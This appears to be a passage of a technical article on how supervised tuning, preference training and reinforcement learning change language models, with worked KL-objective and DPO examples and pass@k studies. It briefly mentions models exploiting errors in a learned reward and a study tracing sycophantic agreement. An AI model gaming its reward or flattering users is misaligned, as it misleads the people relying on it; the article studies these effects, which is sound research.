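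The models must share a vocabulary because the rule adds logits token by token. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte, the unit computers use to store text. A pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models could then steer Llama 3.1 8B, and the combination consistently did better than both Llama alone and the small tuned model.

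Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, use the small tuned model much more sparingly. They noticed that base models tend to be uncertain at the positions that tuning shifts. In one comparison, when the base model's top token had a probability below 0.1, the tuned version had a different top token over 90 per cent of the time. Their program therefore lets the large base model write until its top probability drops below a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4, takes one word from the small tuned model, and then returns to the large one. The small model supplies about a tenth of the text.

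Across eleven benchmarks, the base version of Llama 2 70B averaged 33.8 per cent and the 7B chat model averaged 42.5. Combined, they reached 57.9, slightly more than the 70B chat model's 56.7. The most striking result was on a task that involves joining the last letters of several words. Gemma 2 27B solved 6.7 per cent of these problems and the small tuned Gemma solved 4.7 per cent, but the combination solved 86 per cent. Neither model learned anything new for this, so the large one must already have been able to do most of the steps once the text followed a suitable approach.

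Much of the mathematics shortfall described above may come from the arithmetic on logits rather than from a missing ability. With nudging, the Llama 2 70B base model solved 46.2 per cent of the school mathematics problems, close to the chat version's 48.5 per cent. But Gemma 2 27B still scored about 11 points below its tuned version on the same problems, even with nudging.

### The same parts at different strengths

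Similar outputs could still come from different internal mechanisms, as with the two programs for adding numbers. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, looked inside base and tuned versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They gave each model a false statement followed by the beginning of the same statement, for example "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". The base models repeated the false answer in 65 to 87 per cent of cases, and the tuned models in 22 to 37 per cent.

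The researchers ranked attention heads by how strongly a small change in each head's output would affect the choice between the false answer and the true one. Eight or nine of the top ten heads were the same before and after tuning. The connections between components changed more, with 28 to 38 of the top 50 in common. To test whether the heads mattered, the researchers replaced the outputs of the five heads that most favored the false answer with average values. This lowered the rate of false answers by 31 to 83 percentage points in the base models and by 10 to 34 in the tuned models, which started with a lower rate. Replacing the outputs of random heads in the same layers had almost no effect.

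So tuning appears to have strengthened or weakened existing parts of the model rather than built new ones. The resistance it produced was also narrow. Both base and tuned models accepted the false claim at least 88 per cent of the time when several sentences of invented detail supported it.

Two other studies from 2026 also suggest that later training mostly adjusts mechanisms already present in the base model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* examined why models agree with a user's stated opinion, and found the mechanism already present in the base model. Later training more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest early heads that carry the opinion, from 0.051 to 0.116, but left the retrieval of the answer almost unchanged. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* studied anchoring, in which an estimate shifts towards a number mentioned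 earlier. Base and tuned versions shared about 65 per cent of their most important connections. Within a single model, the circuits for a low and a high anchor shared 66 to 71 per cent, so tuning altered the circuit only slightly more than changing the number did.

Older results are more mixed on whether fine-tuning changes the connections between a model's components. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit for keeping track of objects. Pandere and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which fine-tuning for arithmetic kept the important components but changed the connections between them. Most of these experiments use tasks that a base model can already do in some form, which makes it easier to find reuse of existing circuits. Many of the tuned models have probably also had preference training, so the results don't isolate the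 effect of supervised fine-tuning.

Tuning also changes how a model processes some inputs much more than others. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared the internal vectors of Gemma 2 9B before and after instruction tuning. The vectors matched closely at every depth when the input was an ordinary web page, but diverged in the later layers when it was an instruction.

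## What does training on preferences and rewards change?

Supervised fine-tuning needs someone to write good responses, but recognising a good response is often easier than writing one. In preference training and reinforcement learning, the model usually writes the responses, a person or a program judges them, and training makes the better ones more probable. Each judgment covers a whole response, which the model produces one token at a time, so training has to use a single score to adjust many next-token distributions.

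### From comparisons to rewards

A program can reward right answers to mathematics problems, but most requests have no such check, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to imitate human judgments. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each prompt, and a person picks the better one. The reward model often starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, with a new last layer that outputs a single number *r* for the whole response. Its training assumes that only the difference between two rewards matters for which response people prefer:

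$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}}$$

This is a softmax over the scores of two responses. If the first response scores one point higher, the model predicts that people will prefer it 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to give the highest possible probability to the choices people made.

People often disagree about which response is better. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two projects in which pairs of annotators agreed on only 68 and 72 per cent of comparisons. A learned reward therefore estimates a typical preference among the people the developer hired.

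Training on rewards runs in a loop. The model samples responses to a batch of prompts, each response gets a reward, the weights change slightly, and the changed model samples again. In the simplest method, each token in a response gets the same update as it would in a supervised example, multiplied by the response's reward minus the average reward. If the average is 0.4, a response containing "floor" that earns 1 raises the logit of "floor" 0.6 times as strongly as a supervised example would, and one that earns 0 lowers it 0.4 times as strongly. All tokens in the response share this multiplier, including those that didn't affect the reward. PPO and GRPO, two widely used methods, add refinements, such as limiting how far one step can move the probabilities.

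### The objective and its optimum

A model that maximised the average reward and nothing else would give all its probability to the highest-scoring response. As Korbak and colleagues point out, this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They cite work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks in which training on reward alone made text less fluent and more repetitive. A learned reward also has errors, which the model may come to exploit, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model $P_0$, which is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning:

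$$J(P) = \sum_y P(y)\, r(y) - \beta\, D(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

The sum is over all possible responses *y* to a given prompt, and β is the penalty per unit of KL divergence.

A short derivation gives the best possible distribution. Writing out the divergence and moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into

$$J(P) = -\beta \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{P_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The quantities in the denominator do not sum to one. Dividing them by their total, *Z*, gives a proper distribution:

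$$P^*(y) = \frac{P_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y P_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(P) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D(P \,\|\, P^*)$$

Only the last term depends on *P*. Since a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, the optimum is $P^*$, which is each response's starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

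Suppose a model asked for 17 × 6 can give only three responses: "It is 112" with a probability of 0.70, "102" with 0.25 and "It is 102" with 0.05. The first is wrong and earns a reward of 0, and the other two earn 1. With β = 0.5, a reward of 1 multiplies a response's probability by *e*², or 7.39, before rescaling. The table compares the optimum with some alternatives.

| Distribution | "It is 112" | "102" | "It is 102" | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective |
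|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |
| Only "102" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.386 | 0.307 |
| Right answers in their old ratio | 0 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 1 | 1.204 | 0.398 |
| Optimum | 0.240 | 0.633 | 0.127 | 0.760 | 0.450 | 0.535 |

The two right answers keep their ratio of 5 to 1 because the same factor multiplies both. Rewards change the ratio only between responses that score differently.

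A smaller β increases the effect of the same reward. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 in most of their experiments. That value would multiply the odds of a right answer by about 22,000 and leave "It is 112" with a probability of 0.0001. But a response with an initial probability of 10<sup>−30</sup> would still be below 10<sup>−25</sup>. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that whole sequences can have probabilities this small.

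### Rewards as evidence

Korbak and colleagues point out that the formula for the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule, which revises probabilities given new evidence. The starting model is the prior, the factor exp(reward/β) is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the optimum, so the rewards in the example could equally be −1, 0 and 0. The factors are then 0.135, 1 and 1. Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, interpret such factors as the probability that each response counts as a success. Given that a response succeeded, the weight of "It is 112" is multiplied by 0.135 and falls from 0.70 to 0.095. The other two responses keep their combined weight of 0.30, so the total is 0.395, and 0.095 is 24 per cent of that, as in the table.

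As β shrinks, a wrong answer's chance of counting as a success goes to zero. The optimum then approaches the starting model's own distribution over right answers, with probabilities of 0, 0.833 and 0.167. Sampling from the starting model and discarding every wrong answer would give the same distribution. In this limit the trained model would still be predicting, in a sense, how the starting model would continue, given that its answer turns out to be right. The KL divergence from the starting model to this distribution is −log *a*, where *a* is the starting accuracy. Reaching perfect accuracy from 30 per cent requires a divergence of 1.204, and reaching it from 1 per cent requires only 4.6.

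The Bayesian reading fits learned rewards less well, because the exponential of a learned reward does not measure how often any real event happens, and the developer decides how strongly the evidence counts by choosing β. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) describe reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as one way to condition a predictive model, but are unsure whether this is the best way to think about models trained on human feedback. Korbak and colleagues also mention that their account doesn't explain why, in experiments, the average reward rises during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

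This reading usefully separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. Training approximates the posterior by changing the weights, while a sampler can approximate it by rejecting unacceptable responses and drawing again. A developer who dislikes the resulting text can then ask whether the target was wrong or the approximation was poor.

### Training on preferences directly

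The same formula makes it possible to skip the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{P^*(y)}{P_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Nobody can compute *Z* for a real model, because it sums over every possible response. But *Z* is the same for all responses to one prompt, and human preferences are assumed to depend only on the difference between two rewards, so it cancels. If $y_w$ is the response that a person preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected, the model can train directly on the loss

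$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{P(y_w)}{P_0(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{P(y_l)}{P_0(y_l)}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

This method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. The example shows that the cancellation works. At the optimum, the first term, for "102", is 0.5 × log(0.633/0.25) = 0.465, and the second, for "It is 112", is 0.5 × log(0.240/0.70) = −0.535. They differ by exactly 1, as do the original rewards.

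At the start of training both terms are zero, so the model in effect gives each response a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is large if the model ranks the two responses in the wrong order and small if it already ranks them correctly. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a model without this weighting, it wrote summaries consisting mostly of the word "when".

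With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO and needed no sampling during training. The drawback is that the model learns from a fixed set of responses rather than from new ones it writes as it changes. Cohen and colleagues say that methods using fresh samples consistently outperform purely offline methods such as DPO. The loss also depends only on the difference between the term for the preferred response and the term for the rejected one. It can therefore fall while both responses become less probable, provided the rejected one falls faster, and the lost probability then goes to responses that nobody compared.

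### What each token leads to

Although the reward belongs to a whole response, the optimum also determines every next-token distribution. To find it, let *x* be the text so far and *c* a complete continuation. The value of *x* is

$$V(x) = \beta \log \sum_c P_0(c \mid x)\, e^{r(x,c)/\beta}$$

This value is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(reward/β) over the continuations that the starting model would write. It is close to the ordinary average reward when β is very large, and close to the best reward still attainable when β is very small.

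The chain rule again gives the probability of a next token *v* by division. Under the optimum, the total probability of responses with a given opening is the opening's starting probability times exp(*V*/β), divided by *Z*. Dividing the total for *x* followed by *v* by the total for *x* cancels the *Z*s and leaves

$$P^*(v \mid x) = P_0(v \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{V(x,v) - V(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

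Training makes a token more probable if the token raises the value and less probable if it lowers the value. Two of the three responses in the example begin with "It", so the starting model gives "It" a probability of 0.75. The calculation below treats each word or number as one token.

| Text so far | Next token | Starting probability | *V* before | *V* after | Factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
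| (none) | "It" | 0.750 | 0.535 | 0.177 | 0.489 | 0.367 |
| (none) | "102" | 0.250 | 0.535 | 1 | 2.533 | 0.633 |
| "It is" | "112" | 0.933 | 0.177 | 0 | 0.701 | 0.655 |
| "It is" | "102" | 0.067 | 0.177 | 1 | 5.182 | 0.345 |

A right answer can begin with "It", but training halves that word's probability because the starting model usually goes on to write 112, which is wrong. Greedy decoding would now answer "102", although 112 is still the more likely answer after "It is" in the trained model. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives back 0.240, 0.633 and 0.127.

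The trained model still outputs a next-token distribution, but a token's probability now depends on the kind of response it tends to lead to, as well as on how likely it is as a continuation. Training adjusted the weights using rewards for complete responses, so a forward pass can estimate a token's effect from the text so far, without trying out continuations.

The calculation can also take place outside the network. *V*(*x*) is the same for every candidate token, so the formula amounts to adding *V*(*x*, *v*)/β to the starting model's logits. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses a related rule, in which a separate network estimates values and the sampler combines them with the logits of an unchanged model. This rule penalises divergence from that model token by token, which the paper describes as more restrictive than the whole-response objective.

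Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that the logits of any language model, including one trained only on text, are the optimal values for *some* reward function. So being able to describe a model's distribution as optimal for a reward is no evidence that training gave the model a goal. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) points out that the logarithms of the token factors at the optimum must add up to reward/β − log *Z*, a condition that an arbitrary judge's scores need not satisfy.

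### When the reward is the text's own probability

Whole-text sharpening, which Karan and Du approximated by repeated rewriting, turns out to be a special case of the same objective. If the reward is the logarithm of the starting model's probability for the text, then

$$P^*(y) \propto P_0(y)\, e^{\log P_0(y)/\beta} = P_0(y)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

Tomihari and Sato (2026) prove this in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* and use it to connect sampling with training. When β = 1, the exponent is 2. In the earlier example, token A had a probability of 0.4 and a single continuation, while token B had a probability of 0.6 and three equally likely continuations. The average of exp(reward) is 0.4 after A and 0.2 after B. The weights are 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for A and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for B, which gives A a probability of 57 per cent, the same as squaring the probability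 of every text.

This kind of reward contains no information from outside the model, so it improves answers only to the extent that the model already gives right answers higher probability. Tomihari and Sato express this condition as a covariance between the two rewards. They also trained models on samples from the sharpened distribution, and these models could match or exceed the slow sampler's results with much less computation per answer. Researchers disagree about how far ordinary reinforcement learning on checked answers amounts to the same sharpening.

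### Where the theory stops

The formula describes an optimum that training may not reach. There are too many possible responses to list, so methods such as PPO only approximate the optimum from samples. The network may also be unable to represent it. To choose the right first token of a proof, the network would need to compute how often each opening leads to success, which may take more computation than a single forward pass allows. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) cites proofs that, for some starting models and quite simple checks, no model that writes token by token can match the distribution over texts that pass.

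Dymetman gives an example of this that is small enough to calculate exactly. Each text is three tokens long and each token is 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible texts. The nine texts whose first and last tokens match count as right, and the starting model produces one of them about 35 per cent of the time. The model being trained predicts each token from only the previous one, so it has no direct access to the first token when it picks the last. In theory, reducing β should bring it closer to producing all nine right texts in the proportions the starting model gives them. But at β = 0.2 it gave 97 per cent of its probability to 000, 111 and 222, which it could produce by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1 it gave 97 per cent to 000 alone.

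Other settings of the same small model were much closer to the ideal distribution, but they were right less often, so they scored lower on the objective. A version that used all the earlier tokens, and could therefore represent the optimum, also collapsed when β was small. Real language models can use all the earlier text, so the example shows a possible cause of collapse but not how severe it is in practice.

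The size of β is also hard to interpret when rewards are only right or wrong. If the starting model is right with probability *a*, the accuracy at the optimum is

$$\mu = \frac{a\, e^{1/\beta}}{1 - a + a\, e^{1/\beta}}$$

To reach 90 per cent accuracy, β has to be 0.23 for a model that starts at 10 per cent and 0.45 for one that starts at 50 per cent. Dymetman suggests choosing the target accuracy first and working out β from it.

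Some recent work on long mathematical reasoning drops the KL penalty, on the grounds that it holds the model back unnecessarily. With right-or-wrong rewards, the objective then no longer has a single optimum. Any split of probability between "102" and "It is 102" earns a perfect average of 1, so the path of training decides which split the model ends up with. Suppose gradient ascent on the average reward adjusts the logits of the three responses directly, in very small steps. The more probable right answer then gains probability faster, and the ratio between the two grows from 5 to 1 at the start to 19 to 1 at 90 per cent accuracy and 61 to 1 at 99 per cent.

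A model trained without a penalty may still stay fairly close to the starting model. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that, of the many ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends towards those with a small KL divergence from the original model. Across the paper's experiments, this divergence also correlated closely with how much of its earlier skill a model lost, with a squared correlation of 0.96 according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). But a small divergence doesn't guarantee that the answers keep their old proportions. In the three-response example at 99 per cent accuracy, the ratio is twelve times as large as before, yet the divergence is 1.26, not far above the minimum of 1.14 for that accuracy.

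A KL penalty can also keep training stable. In small experiments with models trained from scratch, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that, without a penalty, GRPO's errors increased during training when rewards were rare and came only at the end of a text. The penalty in these experiments measured divergence from the model that had recently generated the samples, rather than from a fixed starting model, so the formula for the optimum does not apply to them.

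### How the starting distribution shapes the result

At the theoretical optimum, training multiplies the probability of a rare right answer by the same factor as that of a common one, but in actual training the model must first write the answer before it can be rewarded. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in controlled experiments, reported in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They rewarded models for producing one film quotation and varied how likely the models were to produce it beforehand. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that included the quotation raised this starting probability, and training in the opposite direction lowered it.

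| Model | Unmodified, before (%) | Unmodified, after (%) | Raised, before (%) | Raised, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 42.8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 3.52 | 99.9 | 28.8 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | 8.0 | 92.5 |

The suppressed versions all began at 0.00 per cent and stayed there. The largest unmodified model also learned nothing. It did not produce the quotation once in 10,000 samples, so it probably never earned the reward during training. Qwen2 7B produced the quotation about once in 28 attempts and, after about 40 steps without visible progress, learned it almost perfectly.

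Rewarding partial success can help when a model too rarely produces the full answer. Clay and colleagues rewarded Qwen3 1.7B for getting closer to the quotation, measured by the number of edits needed to make its text match. It then produced the exact quotation almost half the time, compared with 10 per cent under the all-or-nothing reward. But for the version with a raised starting probability, the partial reward worked less well than the all-or-nothing one, probably because near misses already earned a good score.

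The researchers repeated the experiment with a competition problem that asks for the number of pairs of whole numbers satisfying an equation. Qwen2.5 7B solved it in 3.9 per cent of attempts before training and in 10.2 per cent after training on a right-or-wrong reward. When another model gave partial credit for five intermediate results, the figure rose to 92.2 per cent. The successful solutions combined steps differently from the worked solution they had used for fine-tuning. The suppressed version still never reached the right answer, but its average partial reward rose to about 0.6, so it relearned some of the steps.

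Factors other than the starting probability evidently matter too. With all-or-nothing rewards, Qwen2 7B went from 3.5 per cent to nearly 100 per cent on the quotation, while Qwen2.5 7B went from 3.9 per cent to only 10 per cent on the mathematics problem. The partial rewards also required the researchers to already know the solution to the one problem they trained and tested on, which is seldom possible for unsolved problems.

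Clay and colleagues also trained models on random rewards, drawn between 0 and 1 regardless of the response. Every response earns the same reward on average, so the theoretical optimum is the starting model, but training still changed the models. After training on 100 mathematics prompts, a fine-tuned version of OLMo 3 fell from 86 to about 32 per cent on grade-school mathematics, but lost only two or three points on general knowledge and on following instructions. With 10,000 prompts on mixed subjects, its scores collapsed on all three and its distributions became much more spread out.

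Qwen2.5-Math 7B, by contrast, improved at mathematics when trained with random rewards on the narrow set of prompts. Clay and colleagues think that random rewards on a few repeated prompts reinforce whatever a model already tends to write, which helps if its answers are mostly right. This does not easily explain OLMo's large decline, since OLMo's answers were also mostly right at the start. The narrow and broad sets also differed in subject and size, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of variety from that of repetition.

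## Does reinforcement learning add abilities the base model lacked?

A model has to write a correct answer before a reward can reinforce it. Many researchers conclude that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards only makes a model more likely to write answers its base model already wrote occasionally, which they call sharpening. Others report expansion, in which the trained model solves problems the base model could not. Both sides usually test this by having the base and trained models attempt each problem many times.

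### Many attempts at each problem

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of *k* attempts. If a single attempt at problem *i* succeeds with probability $p_i$ and attempts are independent, all *k* fail with probability $(1-p_i)^k$. Over *m* problems, the expected score is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1 - (1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves the first with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.02. Training raises the first probability to 0.9 and lowers the second to 0.

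| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.450 |
| 4 | 0.419 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0.546 | 0.500 |
| 32 | 0.738 | 0.500 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.500 |

With one attempt the trained model does almost three times as well, but from the seventh attempt on the base model is ahead.

Researchers don't know these probabilities, so they draw *n* samples per problem, count the *c* right ones and estimate

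$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

This is the chance that *k* samples picked from the *n* include at least one right answer. A problem that a model solves once in 512 samples counts as half solved at *k* = 256.

In the example, the trained model's chance of solving the second problem could not be zero under plain sampling, because softmax gives every text some probability, though top-p sampling, which many of these studies use, sets some probabilities to zero. If that chance were 0.001, the model's pass@k would be 0.61 at 256 attempts and practically 1 at 10,000. Under plain sampling, "absent from the base model" can therefore only mean out of reach within some number of attempts. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that after 256 failures in a row, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the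 chance of success is below about 1.2 per cent.

A model given many attempts can also solve a problem by luck. Many of these studies use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right answer within 256 attempts on about 23 per cent of the problems.

### How training can lose a problem

GRPO, the algorithm in most of these experiments, samples a group of answers to each problem. It weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every answer in the group is wrong, all the weights are zero and the problem teaches the model nothing. A group of *G* answers is useful only if it contains both a success and a failure, which happens with probability

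$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

In a group of 16 sampled answers, the chance that at least one is correct is 0.997 for a problem the model solves 30 per cent of the time and 0.28 for one it solves 2 per cent of the time. The easier problem therefore produces many more of the updates. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so those updates may lower its chance of solving the harder one.

The usual objective does not require such a loss. At the optimum of a right-or-wrong reward with a KL penalty, the odds of a right answer rise by the same factor on every problem. A factor of 21 would raise the chance of a right answer from 0.3 to 0.9 on the first problem and from 0.02 to 0.3 on the second, so pass@k would rise at every *k*. When pass@k falls, the more likely cause is how training is done in practice, for instance with no KL penalty or too few samples.

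### The case for sharpening

The best-known evidence comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models with their trained versions across several model families, training algorithms, and mathematics and coding tasks. Training improved the results of a single attempt, but when the models had many attempts at each problem (large *k*), the trained versions generally scored no higher than the base models and sometimes scored lower. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models already contained all the reasoning paths of the trained models.

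Cai and colleagues saw the same average pattern in five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning changed their average pass@256 by −0.5 points, but some scores moved much more, in both directions. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 73.6 to 55.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, while Qwen3 8B rose from 12.2 to 36.7 per cent on AIME 2025. The AIME result is based on only 30 problems.

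In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined 29 grade-school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B got wrong under greedy decoding but solved after reinforcement learning. The base model attempted each problem 64 times with ordinary sampling. It solved 23.5 per cent with one attempt, 78 per cent within eight and all 29 within 64.

So the base model could already solve all of these problems. But it hardly needed a new ability to improve, because it already succeeded on nearly a quarter of its attempts. The result can't show what happens on problems it solves once in ten thousand attempts.

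### What changes inside the network

Du and colleagues also compared a model's internal vectors before and during training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each vector into a small number of active features. Separately trained autoencoders number their features arbitrarily, so the researchers trained a single one on vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct and all its later checkpoints. Any given feature then corresponded to the same direction throughout. (This "base" model had already had instruction tuning.)

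Only about ten features changed substantially. The largest change in layer 27, near the output, was more than four times the largest in layer 6. The features that strengthened mostly marked arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and the beginnings of new steps. Some that weakened related to the objects and units in the problem.

When the researchers added the strengthened features to the untrained model, its score rose from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, slightly above the trained model's 17.5. Most of the early gain came from putting answers in the format the grading program required. The share of responses in that format rose from 9.2 to 60.0 per cent, while accuracy regardless of format changed much less.

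A separate group of features mattered for the arithmetic itself. Removing them greatly reduced accuracy, but adding them to the untrained model recovered only a small part of the gain from training. A fixed change to the vectors evidently can't reproduce everything training does.

### Sharpening without any training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base distribution, sampling from a sharpened version of it should work about as well. Karan and Du tested this with their rewriting sampler, which sharpens whole texts rather than single tokens. In their main experiments, they aimed to raise each text's probability to the power of 4. The sampler built answers of up to 3,072 tokens in blocks of 192 and tried ten rewrites after each block.

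The table gives their accuracy in per cent. The coding test, HumanEval, consists of short programming tasks, and the science test, GPQA Diamond, consists of difficult multiple-choice questions.

| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, coding | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
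| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, science | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, coding | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

The Qwen results support the idea of sharpening, although a low temperature alone produced about two thirds of the gain on MATH-500. The Phi results are weaker evidence because reinforcement learning barely improved that model's mathematics and damaged its coding, which made the trained model easier to outperform. Karan and Du also compared results on MATH-500 with several attempts per problem. Power sampling did better than the trained Qwen model and matched the base model when the number of attempts, *k*, was large.

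The sampler needs no rewards, but it is slow. A rewrite from a random position regenerates half the text on average. For answers of *T* tokens, blocks of *B* tokens and *N* rewrites per block, the cost relative to ordinary sampling is about

$$\frac{N T}{4B}$$

which comes to 8.84 for their average answer of 679 tokens.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried the same sampler on harder problems in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026). They trained Qwen3 base models with GRPO, without supervised fine-tuning first, and allowed every method up to 8,192 tokens per answer. The figures are again single-attempt accuracy in per cent.

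| Model and test | Greedy | Sampling at temperature 0.6 | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, MATH-500 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 18 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning in the 4B model, and 19 and 27 per cent in two other models. Karan and Du found a larger share partly because they measured from unsharpened sampling, whereas the baseline here used a temperature of 0.6, which already sharpens somewhat. On AIME, the sampler gave no consistent gain over ordinary sampling and was never clearly better than greedy decoding. With the sampler, the share of responses with no final answer also rose from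 12.2 to 22.4 per cent, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7 to 13.1 per cent.

### Is the sampler at fault, or the target?

These failures would count against sharpening only if the sampler came close to the sharpened distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that it doesn't with a realistic amount of computation. Whole blocks of tokens differ so much in probability that, at high powers, the sampler accepts almost only rewrites that make the text more probable, and it stops changing the text once it has found a probable one. It therefore searches for likely texts, whereas true samples from the sharpened distribution would also include less likely ones.

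A simple search did almost as well as Power-SMC, a faster sampler aimed at the same distribution. The search ran 16 low-temperature samples side by side and, after every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and copied them. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 70.0 per cent on MATH-500 with this search, 70.6 per cent with Power-SMC and 63.1 per cent with low-temperature sampling alone.

Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the sharpened distribution, using the text's own log probability as the reward. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 78.4 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.4 at a low temperature, and 41.0 per cent on the science questions, compared with 35.1. Phi-3.5-mini gained only 1.9 points on MATH-500 and did slightly worse on the science questions. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B collapsed into giving answers too short to be useful.

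That collapse resembles GPT-2's early stopping under very wide searches, because strong sharpening also favors short texts. In the AIME tests, reinforcement learning instead made responses longer, from an average of 3,248 tokens for the 4B base model to 6,504 for the trained model. Reinforcement learning on hard problems therefore can't simply raise every text's probability to a power. It could still sharpen the model in the looser sense of making successful answers more frequent.

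Mild sharpening can also raise pass@k, which makes the measure less reliable for telling sharpening apart from new abilities. Talwar and colleagues found that sharpening with a power of 1.5 increased pass@k at large *k*. Suppose a right answer has a probability of 0.02 and 980 different wrong answers have 0.001 each. A power of 1.5 raises the right answer's probability to 0.08, and a power of 4 raises it to 0.99. Sharpening can thus make a right answer much easier to sample if the wrong answers are scattered, so a rise in pass@k does not prove that training added anything from outside the base distribution.

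### Borrowing the trained model's tokens

Another way to find out what training added is to insert a little of the trained model's output into the base model's. Zhang and colleagues ran the base and trained versions of Qwen3 4B on the same text at every step. They sampled from the base model when both versions had the same most probable token, and otherwise used the trained model's most probable token.

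On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, the base model's accuracy was 10.00 per cent and the trained model's was 19.32 per cent. When the trained model supplied only about 4 per cent of the tokens and the base model supplied the rest, accuracy was 18.44 per cent. This recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain, with an uncertainty range of 77 to 109 per cent. Meng and colleagues had earlier reported a similar recovery with a different rule for choosing which tokens came from the trained model.

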